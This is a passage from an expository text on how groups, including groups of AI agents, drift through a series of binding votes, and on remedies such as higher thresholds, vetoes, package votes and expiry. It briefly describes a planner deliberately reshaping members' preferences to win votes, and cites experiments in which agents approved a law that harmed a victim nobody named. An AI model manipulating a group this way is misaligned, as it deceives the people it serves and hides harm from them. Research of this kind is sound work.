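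All these detectors assess how agents perform tasks, and none tests whether a series of binding votes has left every member worse off. Their error rates are therefore only a rough guide to how well similar methods would work on votes.

### When the members themselves have changed

A direct vote can miss drift if members' preferences have changed along the way, as happened to the three colleagues who got used to three office days.

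A group of AI agents can check for drift by asking its original members, whereas people can only try to remember what they used to want. Before the first vote, the group saves each agent's model version, instructions and memory. Later, it starts unchanged copies from these records, describes the starting state and the present one to each copy, and asks which it prefers. If the copies and the current members all prefer the starting state, the group has drifted, whether judged by its members' original preferences or their current ones. If the copies prefer the starting state but the current members prefer the present one, the members' preferences have changed.

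The group can also use the copies to separate learning from drift, by giving them the evidence that the current members have seen since the start. If the copies then also choose the present state, the current members have probably learned something. If the copies still prefer the starting state, the change probably came from habit or a new aim.

Şenol shows that an agent's history can change its answers even when the facts are the same. Three models each attempted 48 mathematics problems that arrived in pieces, once with their own earlier replies in view and once without. In 34 of the 144 pairs of model and problem, the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in five it succeeded only with them. Şenol suggests comparing an agent's answers with those of a version without the history as a possible warning signal, but has not tested this. An expert can also say which version answered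 a mathematics problem correctly, whereas a preference may change without either version being mistaken.

There are good reasons not to let the copies decide. They have not experienced the present arrangement and will not have to live with it. If they had a veto, the group could never adopt a new aim, even one its members now held for good reasons. A group of people would not normally let its members' opinions from ten years ago overrule their current ones.

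But ignoring the copies would mean judging a series of decisions by members' final approval, even when the decisions helped produce that approval by changing what members want. A planner who had deliberately changed their preferences could then cite a unanimous vote as proof that nothing was wrong.

A reasonable compromise is to let the copies' verdict trigger a review but not reverse a decision. The current members would have to explain what changed their minds, and the group could check whether the explanation persuades copies that have not yet answered the question. The members should agree on this procedure before the first vote, while they and their copies still want the same things.

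The answers depend heavily on how the group asks, since even a short note swayed the agents' votes in Rehm's experiments. A long account of what has happened since the start could also influence the copies, as inherited records did in Menon and colleagues' study. The group should therefore give each copy a short, checked description, vary the order of the two options and start a new copy for each question. Someone who did not write the disputed proposals should write the description.

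Copies are not always available or sufficient. A group that uses a company's model may lose access when the company withdraws it. Members who joined later have no copy from the start, and their preferences matter too. In the club that admitted 20 neighbours, the original 100 members could say whether that was a mistake, but their copies' answers would leave out one sixth of the people who now use the bar.

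## Voting rules that limit drift, and what they cost

A group that discovers it has drifted can vote to go back, but by then it may be too late. It can instead adopt rules that make drift less likely. Most of these rules make the status quo harder to change, even when the status quo is bad.

### Choosing the acceptance threshold

The simplest remedy is to require more votes. In the ViSE model, as shown earlier, a proposal helps the group on average when the share of members who gain is above *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the average gain and *L* the average loss. A threshold at exactly that share lets through every such proposal and stops the rest. Malyshev writes it in terms of the ratio *R* = *G*/*L*:

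best threshold = 1/(1 + *R*).

In the opening example, each gain is 1 and each loss is 4, so *R* is 1/4 and the threshold is 80%. A group of three then needs all three votes, and a group of 100 needs 81. If every gain is exactly one unit and every loss four, this threshold rules out drift. In the closest vote that passes in the group of 100, 81 members gain 81 units in total and 19 lose 76, so the group's total never falls and its members cannot all end up poorer. If one and four are only averages, some approved proposals will still cause more loss than gain.

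The best threshold depends on the proposals but not on the size of the group. When gains and losses follow a bell curve, Chebotarev and colleagues put it at 50% if the average is zero, 61% if the average is half a standard deviation below zero, and 71% if it is a full standard deviation below. When proposals are good on average, the best threshold is under 50%, so a minority can pass them. Those who lose a given vote should still come out ahead in the long run, because the gains are larger than the losses and everyone is sometimes on the winning side.

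A worse environment can call for a lower threshold. Malyshev finds this exception in the symmetrical Pareto distribution, where very large gains and losses are fairly common. As conditions start to get worse, many small gains turn into small losses. The remaining gains are larger on average and the losses smaller, so a proposal needs fewer winners to be worthwhile. In the case he plots, the best threshold by his formula falls only from 50% to about 49.6%, or from 66 votes to 65 in a group of 131.

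All these figures apply only if nobody designs the proposals to fit the threshold. Even if a group of 100 requires 81 votes, a planner can cause drift in six steps by burdening a different sixth of the members each time.

### Thresholds that guarantee a stable outcome

A group can also set its voting threshold according to the number of options it faces. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proves that to guarantee that at least one of *T* options can't be defeated by any other, a group must require a proposal to win more than (*T* − 1)/*T* of the votes. With three options that means more than two thirds, and with ten, more than 90%.

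MacIver (2017) gives a simple example of why lower thresholds fail. Ten members rank ten options, and each member's ranking is the previous member's with the top option moved to the bottom. Every option then beats the next one in nine of the ten rankings, and the last beats the first by the same margin, so the group can cycle through all ten options with 90% support at each step. With more members and options, the majorities in such a cycle can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

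No fixed threshold below unanimity is therefore safe in every setting. *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules* (Blair and Pollak, 1982) shows a similar limit for more complicated rules that compare options two at a time, respect unanimous preferences and must work for any set of rankings. If there are more options than members, such a rule can avoid cycles only by letting some member veto a certain number of the comparisons.

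Greenberg has a second result for groups that choose a point in a space, such as a level of spending on schools and another on roads. With *m* dimensions, the result requires that a proposal need more than *m*/(*m* + 1) of the votes to pass, which is more than half for one dimension, two thirds for two and three quarters for three. It also requires that the possible policies form a bounded region without gaps, that voters' preferences be continuous, and that no voter consider a compromise between two policies worse than both of them.

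Meeting Greenberg's condition guarantees that an unbeatable policy exists, but the group may start at a different one. Suppose 100 members choose a policy in two dimensions and require 75 votes for any change, which meets the condition. Five of the possible policies are spaced around a circle. None of the five is a compromise between the others, so members can rank them in any order. Under some rankings, the group can move from the first policy to the fifth in four votes, each opposed by a different 25 members, even though all 100 prefer the first to the fifth.

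*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) shows that a 64% threshold eliminates all cycles, and therefore drift, if members' attitudes are similar enough. It restricts both the form of each member's preferences and how preferences vary across the group. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) uses more general conditions to show that, under a 64% rule, nothing can defeat the average voter's favourite policy.

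To see why 64% can be enough, suppose many voters have ideal points spread evenly over a triangle, and the group's current position is the triangle's centre of gravity. Any line through that point leaves at most five ninths of the triangle on one side, so no proposal can win more than 56% of the votes. With more dimensions, the largest possible share rises but stays below 64%.

The result fails if the voters gather at the three corners instead, because two thirds of them would then support a move away from the centre, as in the three-voter example earlier. A 64% rule is therefore least reliable in a group that has split into separate camps.

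Medieval Venice elected its doge using a threshold of this kind. The procedure, which dates from 1268, required a majority that agrees with Caplin and Nalebuff's formula, according to *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998).

### What a high threshold costs

A threshold is based on the number of supporters, regardless of how much each member would gain or lose, so it blocks some very good proposals. If 70 of 100 members would gain ten units each and the other 30 would lose one each, the proposal would bring the group a net gain of 670 units, but it would fail if it needed 81 votes.

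Waiting for broad agreement also takes time. In a model by the economists Compte and Jehiel, a committee considers random proposals until it adopts one. It waits too long if it requires unanimity, and accepts a poor proposal if the threshold is too low. The best threshold equals the chance that a proposal gives a member more than the average benefit. If 60% of members typically do better than average, 60% of the votes should be enough to adopt a proposal.

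A high threshold also lets a few members hold out for better terms. Suppose ten neighbours would each gain three units from a new drain, and all ten must agree to build it. One of them can refuse unless the others pay her 20 units, which would still leave the other nine seven units better off in total. If two neighbours try this, the group may never build the drain.

*Repeated Voting with Complete Information* (Kwiek, 2012) studies a committee that votes repeatedly on the same two options, at a cost, until one gets enough votes. Under simple majority, the median voter decides the result. When the committee needs a larger majority, power shifts to members with more extreme views. Kwiek does not conclude that simple majority is best, because the result under that rule does not depend on how strongly members feel.

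Finally, a high threshold makes whatever is already in place hard to change, including any harmful decision that passed despite the threshold. Change becomes harder as the group grows. If each member independently has an even chance of supporting a change, at least two thirds will support it about 25% of the time in a group of nine, 5% in a group of 30 and 0.1% in a group of 90. In *Amending the Constitution*, Dixon and Holden (2009) argue that the US Constitution has become much harder to amend for this reason, because American legislatures have grown while the formal requirements have stayed the same.

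The group may also vote to change the threshold. An 80% rule offers little protection if a simple majority can repeal it, because supporters of a harmful proposal can lower the threshold first. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule would win enough votes under it to replace it. In some situations no self-stable rule exists.

### Majority rule with a veto

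Requiring unanimity also makes poor use of what members know. Suppose three members all want the same thing but are unsure whether a reform is good or bad. Each has a private clue that is right two thirds of the time, and they cannot share their clues.

If the reform needs all three votes, the vote of a member whose clue points against it matters only when the other two vote yes, which suggests that their clues favored it. She therefore sometimes votes yes against her own evidence. But whenever she votes no, she blocks the reform, even if the other two clues did favor it.

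Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2016), in *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, recommend letting members vote yes, vote no or veto. A proposal passes if a majority votes yes and nobody vetoes it. A member with a bad clue can then vote no without blocking the proposal alone. In the example, the group makes the better choice about 74% of the time under this rule, compared with about 65% under unanimity.

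Bouton and colleagues prove that under their rule, every member does at least as well as under unanimity, provided that members who share the same goal are equally cautious. Even members who oppose the reform for private reasons do no worse, since they can still block it. The result assumes that members use the "no" option. If nobody does, the rule works the same way as unanimity.

The rule can prevent drift because anyone who would lose from a step can veto it, but members must be willing to do so. If they vote yes to avoid seeming difficult, the rule works like simple majority, and all three proposals in the opening example pass.

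*Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (Bouton and colleagues, 2016) tested the rule with students in groups of nine. Each student saw one ball from a hidden jar, and the group then voted on whether the jar was blue or red. In one setting, 70% of the balls in each jar matched its colour. In the other, red balls were so rare in the blue jar that seeing a single red ball was enough reason to choose red, which was also the status quo. The table shows how often groups chose the wrong jar in the second half of the sessions.

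| Rule | Balls 70% reliable | One red ball decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Majority with veto | 12.7% | 13.3% |
| Unanimity | 38.3% | 10.0% |
| Simple majority | 12.3% | 29.3% |

Majority with a veto did well in both settings. In the second, it did slightly worse than unanimity, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the students earned more when their group was right, so nobody had a private reason to use the veto. The experiment therefore shows that the rule combines information well, but it did not test whether the rule protects members when their interests conflict.

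The advantage over unanimity may also shrink when members talk before they vote, as language-model agents usually do. Members who want the same thing and are equally cautious can share their clues and then make the right choice under either rule.

If a single veto can block a proposal, hold-outs still have a great deal of power. Bouton and colleagues suggest a variant in which a proposal fails only if more than a set number of members veto it, but they have not proved that it works as well. Suppose a group of 100 needs more than five vetoes to block a proposal, and members veto every step that would harm them. Each step that passes can then harm at most five people, so it would take at least 20 steps to leave all 100 members worse off.

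### A bloc that demands a minimum gain

A voting bloc can protect a group without any change to the rules. In the society of 100 described earlier, half the members voted as a bloc, and proposals left each person one unit worse off on average. The society did best when the bloc supported only proposals that gave its own members an average gain of at least about one unit.

When the bloc can pass proposals alone and the other members cannot, Malyshev and Chebotarev's formula sets the bloc's best total demand equal to the outsiders' total expected loss. With a bloc of 60, the 40 outsiders lose 40 units in total on average, so the bloc should demand 40 units, or about 0.67 per member. A bloc of 80 should demand only 0.25 per member.

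Under simple majority, the bloc can remove the pit of losses only if it includes at least 44% of the members. If proposals need more than 60% of the votes, a bloc of 17% is enough. These figures hold for a society of 100 members, as long as the average proposal is less than one standard deviation below zero.

The bloc bears the burden of this restraint, so its members are constantly tempted to lower their demand. Demanding too much also does harm by blocking useful proposals, and it can leave a small bloc worse off than the outsiders.

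Even a selfish bloc prevents drift in the strict sense if it includes at least half the members. No proposal can pass without the bloc's support, so its total wealth only rises and its members cannot all become poorer. Members outside the bloc may still lose heavily, as the other members can when a single member has a veto.

### Voting on whole packages

Another remedy is to vote once on a whole series of proposals. In the opening example, all three members would vote against the three proposals as a package.

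Groups often decide one issue at a time instead. Feld and Grofman believe groups do this because it is simpler and produces a result that looks justified. This method always finds the option that beats every other, if one exists. If none exists, members probably won't notice that a majority prefers some alternative that differs on several issues at once. Ordering the votes carefully protects some decisions (see the section on linked questions), but not budgets.

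Package votes carry their own risk, because they can pass motions that would fail separately. In the vote-trading example, motions A and B each failed when members voted honestly on them one at a time, but the two pass as a package and leave the third member four units worse off. Three such packages would reproduce the opening example.

To prevent this, the package has to include everything the group has decided since the reference state. A council could vote on separate measures throughout the year and then hold a final vote between the accumulated result and the situation in January. If every member preferred the January situation, the final vote would restore it. But that vote could also reject good measures along with bad ones, and drift could still occur over three years even if each year's result beat the situation of the previous January. To prevent that, the council would also need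 to compare the present situation with those of earlier years.

### Compensation and expiry

Full compensation prevents drift because no step leaves anyone worse off, but it gives members a reason to exaggerate their losses. Suppose a proposal gives two members three units each and leaves the third four units worse off. The winners can pay up to six units between them. If the third member claims she would lose six, she gains two. If she claims she would lose seven, the proposal fails, although it could have benefited everyone.

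Approvals can also expire unless the group renews them. This helps when members would no longer approve a measure but nobody bothers to propose its repeal. If the group votes on each renewal separately, however, expiry fails for the same reason that the group in the opening example cannot repeal its three proposals one at a time, so the measures have to expire on the same day and face a single vote.

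Expiry brings extra work and uncertainty. A council that passes one measure a week, each lasting a year, will have a renewal vote every week from the second year on. People may also hesitate to invest in anything that depends on a measure that could soon lapse. If renewal needs 81 votes out of 100, 20 members can end a useful programme by refusing to renew it. Expiry also cannot restore a common that has been sold or recover money already spent.

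### Stricter rules for irreversible steps

A group can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping simple majority for steps it can undo and requiring near-unanimity for the rest. Mistakes in reversible steps do less harm, because everyone will support going back once they notice that the starting state was better.

Someone other than the proposer should decide whether a step is reversible, since calling it reversible makes it easier to pass. That decision also has to take account of earlier steps, as with the association's two sets of records.

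Even requiring unanimity for irreversible steps can fail if the group has already drifted. Suppose three reversible votes have left every member at −2. Someone then proposes an irreversible change that gives each member one unit. Everyone gains, so it passes unanimously, and the group is stuck at −1 when it could have returned to 0. Before any irreversible step, the group should therefore compare the result with the reference state as well as the status quo.

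### What groups of agents have tried

Researchers have tested few of these remedies on groups of agents. The agents in the fishery and the pool game used simple majority, and the simulated towns required 70% of those present, but none of these studies compared thresholds while keeping everything else the same. No published experiment appears to have tested majority with a veto, minimum-gain blocs, package votes, expiring approvals or stricter thresholds for irreversible steps in groups of agents that pass binding rules.

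Rehm's treasury of 100 units, which helped groups survive in the smallest lake, comes closest to a test of compensation. But the shortfall in that lake is at most seven units each round, or 84 over the whole game, so the treasury could cover all of it. The experiment shows that extra resources help, but it doesn't test whether agents would compensate one another from what they already have.

Rehm's figures also allow a rough estimate of what higher thresholds would do when consequences are hard to see. The deferred removal law that named no victim won 54.7% of ballots. A harmless version, which would later raise an agent's catch limit, won about 63%. The table shows how often each law would pass if five agents voted independently at these rates.

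| Votes needed out of five | Deferred removal passes | Harmless version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 73% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% |
| 5 | 5% | 10% |

Higher thresholds block the harmful law more often, but they also block most of the harmless ones. Even under a unanimity rule, the removal law can still pass if agents can propose it repeatedly. With a 5% chance each time, it has about a 45% chance of passing at least once in 12 rounds. Copies of one model may also vote alike, which would make unanimous mistakes more common.

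Unanimity also does not help when members' preferences change, as with the three colleagues who unanimously voted for one office day after another. A higher threshold limits drift only if enough members notice what they are losing and still consider it a loss.

Better information may protect the group in such cases without making harmless laws harder to pass, since those laws have no victim to name. When the deferred law included a line naming the victim, its support fell to 32.6% of ballots. At that rate it would pass a simple majority vote about 20% of the time, less often than the version without that line passes when four votes are required.
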